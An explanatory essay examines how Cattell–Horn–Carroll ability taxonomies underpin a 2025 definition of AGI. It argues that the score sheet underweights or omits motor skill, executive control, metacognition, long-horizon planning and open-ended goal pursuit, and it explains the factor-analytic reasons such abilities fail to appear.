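# Abilities missing from psychometric taxonomies when those taxonomies are used to define AGI

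## How human ability taxonomies came to define AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth of a human mind, rather than one that only plays chess or reads X-rays. Researchers have never agreed on how much breadth is needed, or what kind. One approach is to use a list of abilities from psychology. For more than a century, psychologists have given people batteries of mental tests and sorted the abilities behind the scores into taxonomies. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the best known of these, Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, to score AI systems. A system that can do everything on the paper's list scores 100%, which signifies AGI.

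When AGI is defined by a list of abilities, a system can entirely lack an ability that isn't on the list and still get full marks. Five competences have little or no place in CHC theory, in the AGI definition drawn from it, or in both: motor and embodied skill, executive control, metacognition, long-horizon planning and agency, and open-ended goal pursuit. Some may be truly absent, while others may already be in the tests under a different name. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how psychologists build the taxonomies.

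### Sorting test scores into factors

Suppose that several hundred people take four short tests: vocabulary, general knowledge, number series (what comes after 2, 4, 8?) and figure matrices (which piece completes the pattern?). Each pair of tests has a correlation, which is 0 when a person's score on one test doesn't help predict their score on the other, and 1 when the two scores rise and fall in perfect step. These figures are invented, though real tables often show a similar pattern.

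| | Vocabulary | General knowledge | Number series | Figure matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| General knowledge | 0.70 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Number series | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Figure matrices | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 1 |

The tests in the table fall into two pairs. People with large vocabularies tend to know a lot of facts, and people who are good at number series tend to be good at matrices, but the link between the two pairs is much weaker. Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains a table like this with a smaller number of underlying variables, called factors. Two factors are enough here, one for vocabulary and facts and one for number series and matrices. The method only groups the tests. A psychologist then names each factor based on what its tests have in common, using labels such as "knowledge" and "reasoning".

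None of the correlations in the table is zero, so the two factors correlate, and one can put a further factor above both. The English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that scores on almost any two cognitive tests correlate positively, a pattern he explained by a general factor, g. In *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence*, a chapter written for the OECD, Kyllonen estimates that a general factor accounts for 30 to 70% of the differences between people on any one test.

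Factor analysis can find an ability only if the battery includes tests of it. Kyllonen quotes the psychologist Wendy Johnson, who helped build a rival to CHC theory, as saying that factor analysis "spits back at us only what we put into it". If the four tests above had been two of vocabulary and two of general knowledge, no reasoning factor could have emerged, however well or badly the people in the sample reasoned.

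### The three levels of CHC theory

In the 1930s, Louis Thurstone tested college students on a wider range of tasks than Spearman had used and found seven narrower factors where Spearman had found one general factor. Raymond Cattell and John Horn later separated fluid ability (reasoning about new problems) from crystallised ability (knowledge picked up from a culture), and then added more abilities. In 1993 John Carroll published a re-analysis of 460 data sets and arranged the results in three levels. CHC theory merges Carroll's scheme with Horn and Cattell's. *CHC theory and the human cognitive abilities project* (McGrew, 2009), written by the theory's main architect, describes the two parent models as the consensus among psychometric accounts of human intelligence. The merger left at least one disagreement unresolved. *Giftedness*, in its review of theories of high ability, notes that Carroll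 accepted a general factor and that Horn and Cattell did not.

The hierarchy has g at the top and seventy or eighty narrow abilities at the bottom. Each narrow ability is close to a particular kind of test. Induction, for example, is finding the rule behind a set of examples. The broad abilities are in between. One of them, fluid reasoning, covers induction, step-by-step deduction and quantitative reasoning. Kyllonen's comparison of the models, which draws on a 2018 handbook chapter by Joel Schneider and Kevin McGrew, lists sixteen broad abilities. It marks the seven that appear in the Woodcock–Johnson tests, the commercial battery with the closest ties to the theory.

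| Broad ability | What it covers | In Woodcock–Johnson |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (Gf) | Solving new problems that learned routines do not solve | Yes |
| Comprehension-knowledge (Gc) | Language and knowledge that a culture values | Yes |
| Short-term memory (Gsm) | Holding information in mind and using it within seconds | Yes |
| Long-term storage and retrieval (Glr) | Storing information and recalling it later | Yes |
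| Visual processing (Gv) | Perceiving and mentally transforming shapes and images | Yes |
| Auditory processing (Ga) | Telling sounds apart and putting them together | Yes |
| Processing speed (Gs) | Doing easy mental tasks quickly | Yes |
| Quantitative knowledge (Gq) | Mathematics a person has learned | No |
| Reading and writing (Grw) | Understanding and producing written language | No |
| Domain-specific knowledge (Gkn) | Specialist knowledge, such as mechanics or a foreign language | No |
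| Reaction and decision speed (Gt) | Responding quickly to a single signal or choice | No |
| Psychomotor speed (Gps) | Moving the body quickly | No |
| Psychomotor abilities (Gp) | Coordinating and controlling movement | No |
| Kinesthetic abilities (Gk) | Sensing the body's own position and movement | No |
| Tactile abilities (Gh) | Perceiving by touch | No |
| Olfactory abilities (Go) | Perceiving by smell | No |

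Carroll considered the motor and sensory skills in the last five rows outside his subject, and later CHC theorists added them. They are less well established than the other abilities. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* describes a more recent version of CHC with seventeen broad abilities, three of which, including touch, are unconfirmed. The labels are also defined inconsistently. The textbook *Sensation and Perception* defines kinesthesia as the perception of the body's movement, while *Cognitive Abilities and School Achievement* defines kinesthetic ability as the effective use of one's body for expressive and practical ends. A sensor might meet the first definition but not the second, which requires skilled movement.

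Critics within psychology mostly complain that CHC theory has too many abilities. Kyllonen summarises their objection that the theory keeps expanding, with little justification for some of the additions and too little replication outside the Woodcock–Johnson tests. Both this criticism and the worry that the theory has too few abilities could be right, because it could divide one area too finely and leave out another.

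### What an IQ battery is for

Psychologists mostly give these tests to learn about an individual, very often a child who is struggling at school. Wayne RESA, a school-services agency in Michigan, recommends CHC theory to its staff for seeing how a pupil's cognitive abilities relate to achievement in areas such as reading. Riverside Insights, which publishes the Woodcock–Johnson, lists the difficulties that each subtest may help to clarify.

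To compare one ten-year-old with other ten-year-olds, a test has to give everyone the same task for the same time, with an examiner who explains it, hands over the materials and ends it. One Riverside subtest gives the examinee three minutes to tap pairs of identical numbers in rows of six. Others in the family give one minute to name as many things in a category as possible, or require the examinee to repeat a string of digits in reverse order. None of the 35 Woodcock–Johnson tests that Kyllonen describes lets the examinee decide what to work on. In a few, the examiner returns up to eight days later to check what the examinee remembers, but the examinee doesn't have to do anything in between.

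David Wechsler, who wrote the best-known IQ test for adults, defined intelligence more broadly than IQ tests measure it. *Intelligence across humans and machines* (Da Silveira and Lopes, 2023) cites his definition of intelligence as a person's global capacity "to act purposefully, to think rationally, and to deal effectively with his environment". During a test, the examiner sets the purpose, and the only environment the person has to deal with is a desk in a testing room.

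### Why AI researchers borrowed the list

AI researchers had long tested their systems on tasks, but an engineer can build a system for one particular task. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, went so far as to say that the team behind Deep Blue, with the help of a powerful computer, had really beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov. He argued that general systems call for tests of ability, meaning what a system could do or learn to do outside the tasks its makers had in mind. Tests written for humans were one candidate among several (he also discussed tests derived from the mathematics of information), and they were attractive because someone had already decided which abilities to include. Kyllonen, writing for the OECD, similarly argues that a taxonomy helps evaluators justify their choice of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues, who include McGrew, add that humans are the only existing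 example of general intelligence, and they call CHC theory the most empirically validated model of it. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) starts from the ten domains in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI and compresses them into two, fluid and crystallised, so any ability missing from the ten is also missing from the two.

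### Five competences

Motor and embodied skill is the ability to control a body or robot in a physical setting. Carrying a full cup of tea across a room where a toddler is playing takes this skill, but explaining how to do it or answering questions about a photograph of the room does not.

Executive control, which psychologists also call executive functions, covers the processes that keep behaviour directed at a goal: holding the goal in mind, inhibiting habits, switching and planning. A man who sets out for the pharmacy and knows the way, but absent-mindedly drives to his office, has had a lapse of executive control.

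Metacognition is knowledge of one's own cognitive processes and the ability to monitor and adjust them. For example, a student who thinks she understood a chapter uses metacognition when she notices that she can't explain its main point and rereads it more slowly.

Long-horizon planning means making, carrying out and repairing plans over many dependent steps. Agency means acting over time toward a goal without a new instruction for each step. The two are distinct, but long jobs usually need both. For example, if a wedding venue floods a month before the day, the organiser may have to change the caterer, the invitations and the hotel rooms, which all depend on the venue. Planning is also classed under executive control, with no sharp border between that and long-horizon planning. Long-horizon planning differs mainly in having more dependent steps and needing more frequent repairs to the plan.

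Open-ended goal pursuit is finding, choosing and revising goals when nobody has set one. A child alone in a shed full of scrap wood starts building a raft, finds that it won't hold together, and decides that it would work better as a den. Unlike a wedding organiser, who already knows what a wedding is, the child has to decide both what to make and what would count as success.

### Ways for an ability to go missing

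Psychologists use the term "construct underrepresentation" when a test fails to cover part of what it is meant to measure. Samuel Messick, a theorist of test validity at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, did much to popularize the term. Kyllonen's example is a vocabulary test used to measure verbal ability as a whole, even though verbal ability also includes understanding a paragraph.

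Testers can often leave some abilities out when they test people. Vocabulary and paragraph comprehension correlate, so a good score on one is fair evidence about the other, and the same holds more loosely across all the tests that Spearman studied. But these are correlations among humans, and we need separate evidence that they hold for a machine. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the profile of the models they tested, GPT-4 and GPT-5, as "jagged", with great strength in some domains and near-total failure in others. Gaps in a list of abilities therefore matter more when testing an AI system than when testing a person.

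An ability may be missing because the taxonomy has no entry for it. *How do we measure attention?* notes that CHC theory has no broad ability called attention, and that attention appears in the descriptions of fluid reasoning, working memory and processing speed, as a property of many systems. The paper mentions a similar proposal for executive function. The lack of a heading therefore doesn't show whether the tests miss the ability or spread it over several scores. Settling that requires evidence about particular tests and particular people. Metacognition and open-ended goal pursuit also have no heading among CHC's sixteen broad abilities.

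CHC theory includes motor skill, but Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left it out of their definition of AGI. They wanted to test only the mind, and they attributed motor skill and touch to the quality of a system's "actuators or sensors". Kyllonen had also suggested that psychomotor and sensory abilities might be less central for judging machines, though in the context of a project about future work. One objection to Hendrycks and colleagues' reasoning is that two people with equally sound hands can differ greatly in how well they tie a fishing fly, and it is hard to attribute that difference to their actuators.

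A definition can also include an ability but give it a trivial weight or a weak test. Hendrycks and colleagues include planning as one of five parts of a single domain, on-the-spot reasoning, and define it as devising a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal. The question supplies the goal, and the definition does not require the system to carry out the plan or revise it when a step fails. They also include movement in a limited sense, as the speed and accuracy with which a system moves a pointer such as a virtual mouse. Such gaps are the easiest to overlook because the name of the ability still appears on the list.

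## The 2025 definition of AGI and what its score sheet counts

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning breadth and depth. They divide cognition into ten domains worth 10% each, and split each domain into score-sheet lines worth between 1% and 4%. A system's AGI score is the sum of the points it earns.

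### Ten domains at ten points each

The domains follow CHC theory's broad abilities closely, with some merged and one split in two.

| Domain (10% each) | Closest CHC broad abilities | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Comprehension-knowledge; domain-specific knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Quantitative knowledge | 4% | 10% |
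| On-the-spot reasoning | Fluid reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Short-term memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Long-term storage and retrieval (storage part) | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Long-term storage and retrieval (retrieval part) | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Processing speed; reaction and decision speed; to a lesser extent psychomotor speed | 3% | 3% |
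| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each line of the score sheet describes a task rather than a fixed set of questions, usually with a few examples and often with a pass mark on an existing benchmark. A human grader decides whether the system can do the task. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat passing the benchmark as necessary but not sufficient, because a developer can train a model on questions very similar to those in the test. They accept that different graders may give different scores.

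The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, gave GPT-5's score as 58% in the AI Safety Newsletter issue *New AGI Definition and Senate Bill Would Establish Liability for AI Harms*, but the current version of the paper gives 57%. In August 2026 the project website still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% describes one model from 2025, not current AI systems in general.

### Planning and executive control

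Planning is worth 1%, and its sample question is a travel puzzle. A traveller has fourteen days to spend four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik, and has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. The only direct flights are between London and each of the other two cities. The stays add up to sixteen days, so each of the two flight days has to count for both cities. London has to come second because it is the only city with direct flights to both of the others, and Bucharest has to come last because of the friend. The answer is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14.

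To earn the point for planning, a system must score at least 90% on both Natural Plan, which has planning problems in everyday language, and the Blocksworld part of PlanBench, which is about rearranging stacks of blocks. GPT-5 earned it. But the travel problems in Natural Plan end once the system has written an itinerary, so they don't test whether it can change the plan when a flight is cancelled or a friend falls ill. Planning also counts for little compared with some other abilities. Judging simple patterns in music is worth one point too, and a natural-sounding voice is worth two.

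Executive control has no line of its own. Neither does social skill, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that their tests cover social skill anyway, because empathy comes under general knowledge, reading faces under visual processing, and working out what other people believe under reasoning. One can make a similar case for executive control, which is relevant to at least four lines besides planning:

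- Adaptation (1%) uses the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the system has to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback and drop it when the rule changes without warning. The pass mark is fewer than 15 errors.
- One line of textual working memory (1%) involves editing a short list in the head, for example by adding a number and then reversing the order. Hendrycks and colleagues link it to a narrow CHC ability called attentional control.
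- The dual n-back test (1%) involves following a stream of images and a stream of sounds at once, and noticing when an item matches the one two steps earlier.
- Naming objects quickly (1%) includes a Stroop test. The word "red" appears in blue, for example, and the task is to name the colour of the letters. People slow down when the word and the colour clash, because they have to hold back the habit of reading. The slowdown must be under 90 milliseconds.

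The definition does include tests of executive control, but it is less clear whether they measure it in a machine. A small Stroop slowdown in a person suggests good control over a strong habit, but a machine might show no slowdown because it doesn't have the habit, in which case the test would not measure control. All the tests are also short, and an examiner gives the instructions, so the man who drove to his office instead of the pharmacy might well have passed them.

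### Movement without a body

The item on the score sheet closest to motor skill is pointer fluency, worth 1%. The sample tasks are to draw as many rough circles as possible with a mouse in 30 seconds, to sketch the outline of a Tyrannosaurus, and to close the tabs in a browser one by one. Hendrycks and colleagues don't assume that AGI needs a body, so a virtual mouse is allowed. A system earns the point by matching the speed of an average well-educated adult, which GPT-5 did not do. The task requires aim and timing, but a cursor has no weight and can't knock anything over. Writing speed, which in people depends partly on the hand, is measured as the rate at which a model produces text.

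Embodied reasoning is one of several item types under visual reasoning, which is worth 2% in total. The sample item shows an open suitcase with coloured lines drawn over it, and the system has to choose the line the zipper should follow to start closing the case, without having to close it. The 2% is all or nothing. To earn it, a system must also be good at mental rotation, mental folding, chart reading and other visual tasks, scoring above 80% on each of five benchmarks. One of these, ERQA, tests embodied reasoning, so a system that fails it gets no credit for visual reasoning. GPT-5 scored 0% in this category.

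Four of the sixteen broad abilities in Kyllonen's list have no domain in the definition: psychomotor abilities, kinesthetic abilities, touch and smell. Hendrycks and colleagues say in their paragraph on limitations that they deliberately left out kinesthetic abilities. But they attribute those abilities to "alternative frameworks", naming Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, which treats bodily skill as a separate intelligence. Kyllonen's list shows that CHC theory also includes kinesthetic abilities, though a reader of that paragraph could easily conclude otherwise. McGrew, a co-author of the AGI definition, also co-wrote the chapter behind Kyllonen's list.

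The omission may still be justified, since these abilities are less well established than the others and Carroll left them out too. But the current taxonomy includes them, so leaving them out needs a separate argument.

### Hallucination as a stand-in for metacognition

The score sheet has no line called metacognition. The closest is hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things as facts. Avoiding it counts for 4% of the total score. In one sample question, the system has to describe Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, which never happened. In another, it has to give Dan Hendrycks's birthday without searching, but only if it knows the date. To answer well, it has to notice a false premise or a gap in its own memory. The pass mark is a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 earned any of the 4%.

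This weight is four times that of planning, but a system with poor metacognition could still earn it if it knew almost every answer, because it would rarely need to recognise a question it couldn't answer. No line on the score sheet involves calibration, which means comparing how confident a system is with how often it is right.

Some questions elsewhere on the sheet also have "there is no way to tell" as the right answer. For example, after watching *Star Wars*, the system is asked what Obi-Wan Kenobi gives as Darth Vader's midi-chlorian count, which the film never mentions. Answering correctly takes an accurate memory of the film, but it is a judgement about the film's contents more than about the system's own thinking. The card-sorting test is closer to the other half of metacognition, adjusting one's approach after a mistake, but the examiner spots the mistake and the system only has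 to respond to it.

### Long delays, short tasks

Some of the memory tests last for days. In one, a user teaches the system to clean a certain kind of dataset by rescaling one column, removing the extreme values from another and recoding a third. After a week's worth of other experiences, the system has to clean a new dataset of that kind in the same way. In another test, the system learns a user's preferences, such as always using the Oxford comma, and has to follow them a week later without a reminder. Each test is worth 1%, and GPT-5 scored zero on both.

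These are the closest the score sheet comes to testing sustained work. The system has to remember something for a week, but the task at the end is short, and nothing depends on what it does in the meantime. A wedding organiser has to remember instructions for that long and also carry them out.

A system earns no points for choosing a goal. Some of the fluency tests, such as listing as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute, have no single right answer, but the examiner still sets the goal. In card sorting, the test-taker has to work out a hidden rule but already knows that the aim is to sort the cards correctly.

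### Scoring 97%

Suppose a system completely fails planning, adaptation and pointer fluency but gets full marks for everything else. Its AGI score is 100 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 97%. If it also fails embodied reasoning, it loses the 2% for visual reasoning and scores 95%.

Strictly, neither system would be AGI, because the definition requires a score of 100%. But people may accept a score a few points lower. ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다* ("AGI is coming in 2028") quotes co-author Adam Khoja, who puts the chance of a model scoring 95% or more at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. Both imaginary systems would score at least 95%.

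GPT-5's results show that a real model can be strong on some lines of a domain and fail another. Within on-the-spot reasoning, it got full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other people's beliefs, half marks for induction and none for adaptation. It's reasonable to doubt that anyone will build a system with exactly the gaps described above, since a machine that couldn't plan at all might also have trouble with the mazes under visual processing.

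Small weights matter less for a system that scores 100%, because it has passed every item on the score sheet, including solving the travel puzzle, sorting the cards and closing the browser tabs. Its score would still not show whether it can carry a full cup across a room, keep a project going for a month or find something worth doing on a free afternoon.

### Reasons for the narrow scope

Experiments on robots run by language models can test the argument that motor skill belongs to a system's actuators and not its mind. Hendrycks and colleagues' second reason for the narrow scope is that they want to define human-level AI, not what they call economy-level AI. Their definition covers abilities that well-educated people commonly have and leaves out the specialised know-how of particular jobs. They don't offer the score as a direct predictor of automation. They mention a report that OpenAI and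 Microsoft had considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and reply that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

*A Definition of AGI* uses other names for AI systems with other capabilities. Self-Sustaining AI can operate by itself indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. Recursive AI can do all AI research and development without people, and so produce much more advanced systems. Replacement AI does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. These systems could arrive before or after AGI.

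Separate names are useful because a single term covering all of this would be hard to measure. They work fairly well for motor skill, which comes under Replacement AI. They work less well for agency, because Self-Sustaining AI and Recursive AI require far more than ordinary adults do. Few well-educated adults could run an entire AI research programme alone, but most can manage a house move over several months without daily instructions. That ability exceeds what the AGI score sheet covers but falls far short of the other categories, so it has no place in the scheme, even though the definition takes a well-educated adult as its standard.

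Hendrycks and colleagues give each of the ten domains 10% of the score because they don't know which matters most. In people, tests of fluid reasoning are good predictors of performance on other mental tasks, which might justify giving reasoning more weight, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the same may not be true of AI systems. They also say that other weightings could be reasonable. Their argument for weighting the ten domains equally is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why planning should get only a tenth of one domain.

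Finally, they advise against relying on the total. A system with no long-term memory storage could score 90%, but it would have a kind of amnesia that made it much less useful than one would expect from its score. They therefore recommend reporting a system's profile as well as its score. A profile would certainly show that system's zero in one domain. It would reveal less about the system that scored 97%, which would have 8 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning, 9 out of 10 for speed and full marks everywhere else. One would have to look at the separate lines of the score sheet to discover that it couldn't plan.

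### Stricter averages and missing domains

A different response is to change how the domain scores combine. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that an ordinary average is too forgiving, because a high score in one domain makes up for a very low one elsewhere. In a mind or a machine, a serious weakness can hold back everything that depends on it. Fourati therefore uses a family of averages with an adjustable degree of strictness:

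$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

*n* is the number of domains, *s*ᵢ is the percentage score in each domain, and *p* sets the strictness. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. When *p* is 0, the formula is undefined, so the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of the scores) takes its place. When *p* is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still.

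If a test had only two domains and a system scored 90% in one and 10% in the other, its ordinary average would be 50%, its geometric mean 30% and its harmonic mean 18%. A system that scored 50% in both would get 50% on all three measures. The lower *p* is, the more the weaker domain counts.

Fourati averages the results over values of *p* from −1 to 1 to avoid picking a single one. This lowers GPT-5's score from the earlier figure of 58% to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. The largest single cause of GPT-5's drop is its score of zero for long-term memory storage.

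The exact figures depend on how zeros are handled. The stricter averages don't work when a score is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing each zero with 1% would give about 39%. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because there is no reason for percentages on two unrelated scales to match. The general point about weak domains doesn't depend on the replacement value or the ARC-AGI-2 comparison.

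However, stricter averaging barely lowers the imaginary system's 97% score. Its domain scores are 80% for reasoning, 90% for speed and 100% for the other eight, which gives a geometric mean of 96.8% and a harmonic mean of 96.5%. Its failures are inside domains with high overall scores, so detecting them requires applying the stricter averages to the lines within each domain. Fourati also tries this, and GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning falls from 70% to 19%, mostly because it scored zero for adaptation. The same calculation would cut the imaginary system's reasoning score from 80% to about 6%.

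None of these averages can reflect an ability that the score sheet leaves out, because the formula combines only the *n* domain scores that a grader enters. A system with 100% in all ten domains gets 100% for every value of *p*, even if it can't pick up a pencil. If someone added motor skill as an eleventh domain and the system scored zero in it, the ordinary average would drop to 91% and the harmonic mean to almost nothing. Fourati accepts that any such score depends on the tests behind it, and calls for wider coverage of essential abilities, including planning and long-horizon reasoning.

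## Carroll's survey and why some abilities produce no factor

Much of the evidence for CHC theory comes from *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), in which Carroll re-analyzed data from more than seventy years of other people's studies. An ability could get into his taxonomy only if somebody had already tested for it, and only if the people in the sample differed in it enough to affect the correlations. An ability that every healthy adult has can fail the second condition, however important it is.

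### What went into the survey

Carroll set out to review the existing literature, as he explains in *Survey and Analysis of Correlational and Factor-Analytic Research on Cognitive Abilities*, the book's chapter on methods. An influential earlier survey, from 1951, had covered 69 datasets. In his 1989 progress report, *Factor Analysis since Spearman*, Carroll put his bibliography at nearly ten thousand items, including more than 2,500 factor-analytic studies of cognitive abilities. His main selection, made in 1985, contained 477 datasets. He later dropped a handful, mostly because they weren't in the public domain, and added fewer than a dozen, according to the chapter on the survey's outcomes.

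For each dataset, Carroll looked first for narrow factors and then for broader ones behind the correlations among the narrow ones. He used a version of the Schmid–Leiman procedure, which recalculates the results so that the general factor accounts for everything the narrower factors share, and the narrower factors account only for the rest. Kyllonen reports that Carroll relied mainly on informed but subjective judgement to decide whether factors from different datasets were the same.

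In chapter 13, *Psychomotor Abilities*, Carroll writes that his survey was "not intended to cover" physical and psychomotor abilities. But many of the datasets happened to include tests of them, and recognisable factors appeared anyway. He listed these in the short chapter, mostly without comment, and matched them where he could to earlier researchers' lists. The chapter opens with a remark by the psychologist Paul Fitts that sharp distinctions between cognitive and motor processes serve no useful purpose. Carroll left motor skill out of his theory because it fell outside the subject he had chosen, so its absence isn't evidence that motor tests fail to produce factors.

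Carroll's survey has a chapter each on sight and hearing, but none on touch, smell or the sense of bodily position. Attention posed a different problem, because Carroll found few factor-analytic studies of it. None of his chapters on particular domains has attention or planning in its title.

### The model behind a factor

The statistical model that defines a factor treats each person's scores as a sum of three parts: scores = mean + loadings × factors + error. In symbols,

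$$x = \mu + \Lambda f + \varepsilon$$

Here *x* is the list of one person's scores on all the tests in a battery, and μ is the list of average scores in the whole sample. The person's standing on each factor is *f*, measured from the average, so someone with average reasoning ability has a zero for reasoning. Λ is a table of loadings, with a row for each test and a column for each factor. A loading is how many points a test score rises when the person's standing on the factor rises by one unit. The rest of each score is ε, which includes luck and any skill peculiar to that test.

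Nobody can observe the factors directly. A psychologist has to infer them from the covariances between tests. Covariance is like correlation, except that it keeps the original units. To calculate it, one takes each person's distance from the average on two tests, multiplies the two distances together, and averages the products over the whole sample. If the errors are unrelated to the factors and to one another, the model implies that

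$$\Sigma = \Lambda \Phi \Lambda^{\mathsf{T}} + \Psi$$

Σ is the table of covariances between tests, with each test's variance (its covariance with itself) on the diagonal. Φ is the table of covariances between factors. Λᵀ is the table of loadings with its rows and columns swapped. Ψ has each test's leftover variance on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Factor analysis starts with Σ and estimates values of Λ, Φ and Ψ that come close to reproducing it.

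In the invented example, the four tests (vocabulary, general knowledge, number series and figure matrices) and the two factors are all scaled to have a variance of 1, so covariances equal correlations. Vocabulary and general knowledge correlate at 0.70, so each has a loading of about 0.84 on a knowledge factor, since 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.70. Number series and matrices correlate at 0.65, so each has a loading of about 0.81 on a reasoning factor. Each knowledge test correlates at 0.30 with each reasoning test, so the two factors must correlate at 0.44, because 0.84 × 0.44 × 0.81 is about 0.30. The factors leave 0.30 of the variance unexplained in each knowledge test and 0.35 in each reasoning test.

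The averages, μ, do not appear in the second equation, so if everyone in the sample scored twenty points higher on number series, Σ and the factors would stay the same.

### A skill on which everyone scores 98 to 100

Suppose the psychologist adds a fifth test, in which people carry a full cup across a room several times and are scored out of 100. A third of the sample score 98, a third 99 and a third 100. The average is 99 and the variance is 0.67. A vocabulary test with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 15 points has a variance of 225. Even if the steadiest carriers also had the largest vocabularies, the covariance between the two tests could not exceed about 12. If vocabulary and general knowledge both have a standard deviation of 15, their covariance is about 158. The cup test adds a lot to the mean and almost nothing to the covariance, so no cup-carrying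 factor appears.

Most factor analyses use correlations, which put all the tests on the same scale and so magnify the small differences in the cup scores. This does little to reveal a factor, because when everyone can carry a cup, a difference of a point or two is mostly luck, such as a sneeze, and luck doesn't correlate with scores on other tests. If everybody scored exactly 99, there would be no correlation to calculate.

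Paul Kline warned about this problem in a 1998 textbook, which the blog post *the new psychometrics* summarises. If the people in a sample vary little on some factor, it won't show up properly in the results, so researchers should sample the full range of people. But even the full range of healthy adults will vary very little in a skill that nearly all adults have.

A machine that drops the cup every time would score zero on the cup test, 99 points below the average person, but the factors from the human sample would not reflect this failure. The skill had no effect on the factor analysis because nobody in the sample lacked it. Adding this one machine to a sample of 300 people would raise the test's variance from 0.67 to about 33.

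### No test in the battery, or only one

More obviously, an ability produces no factor if nobody tests it. Carroll acknowledged a version of this problem in his 1995 review of *The Mismeasure of Man*, Stephen Jay Gould's book attacking intelligence testing. He defended factor analysis against Gould at length, but conceded that the nature of the general factor often depends on which tests are analyzed. For example, a general factor derived from mostly verbal tests may be weighted towards verbal ability.

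One test is usually not enough either. If a battery has a single test of planning, the part of planning that it doesn't share with the other tests has nothing to correlate with. In the model, that part ends up in Ψ, along with luck. Planning needs at least two tests, and preferably three or more, to have a factor of its own. Beaujean (2015), in *John Carroll's Views on Intelligence*, notes Carroll's related complaint that many studies from before 1985 had too few tests to yield enough group factors for a sound estimate of the general factor.

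### Tasks that rank people poorly

Psychologists can also test an ability repeatedly and still find only faint correlations, because the scores are unreliable. The reliability of a test is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from stable differences between people, as opposed to error. Low reliability shrinks correlations according to a standard formula:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{r_{xx} \times r_{yy}}$$

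Here *r*ₓₓ and *r*ᵧᵧ are the reliabilities of the two tests. If two abilities truly correlate at 0.6, but each test has a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √(0.4 × 0.4) = 0.24. A study with 100 people could easily find anything from 0.05 to 0.42. In the extreme case of the cup test, if 96% of the variance is luck, the reliability is 0.04, and a true correlation of 0.6 with a vocabulary test of reliability 0.9 would produce an observed correlation of about 0.11.

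The most dependable experiments in psychology are often the worst affected by this problem. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2018) had people do seven classic laboratory tasks and repeat them three weeks later. The tasks included the Stroop test, in which a word can clash with the colour of its letters. Reliabilities ranged from 0 to 0.82, and most were low for such widely used tasks.

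An experimenter wants an effect that everyone shows to about the same degree, while someone ranking people wants them to differ. If a Stroop test slows people by 70 milliseconds on average, their true slowdowns have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 12 milliseconds, the test's reliability is 10² ÷ (10² + 12²), or about 0.41. With fifty people, an experimenter could easily show that the slowdown is real, but would get a poor idea of who has more of it. Several standard tests of executive control are tasks of this kind, so weak correlations among them are poor evidence that executive control is unimportant or doesn't exist.

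Researchers can address this problem with longer tests, larger samples and statistical models that estimate the correlation without the error. But these methods work only if people differ consistently in the ability, at least to some degree, and they can't fix a dataset collected with short tests decades ago.

### Abilities inside the general factor

An ability can also produce no factor of its own because it affects every test. Suppose all four of the invented tests require several minutes of concentration. People who concentrate well would do somewhat better on each one, which would raise all the correlations. Some or all of the 0.30 correlation between the knowledge tests and the reasoning tests could come from concentration. An analysis of those four tests could not separate concentration from anything else they share, and would assign it to the general factor.

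Something like this may well happen in real data. Burgoyne and Engle (2020) attribute part of the correlation among broad abilities to attention control, which allows people to pursue goals despite distractions, depart from habits and keep information in mind. This is close to what other psychologists call executive control. Mashburn and colleagues (2023) conclude that attention is more fundamental than mental speed, its main rival as an explanation of differences in intelligence.

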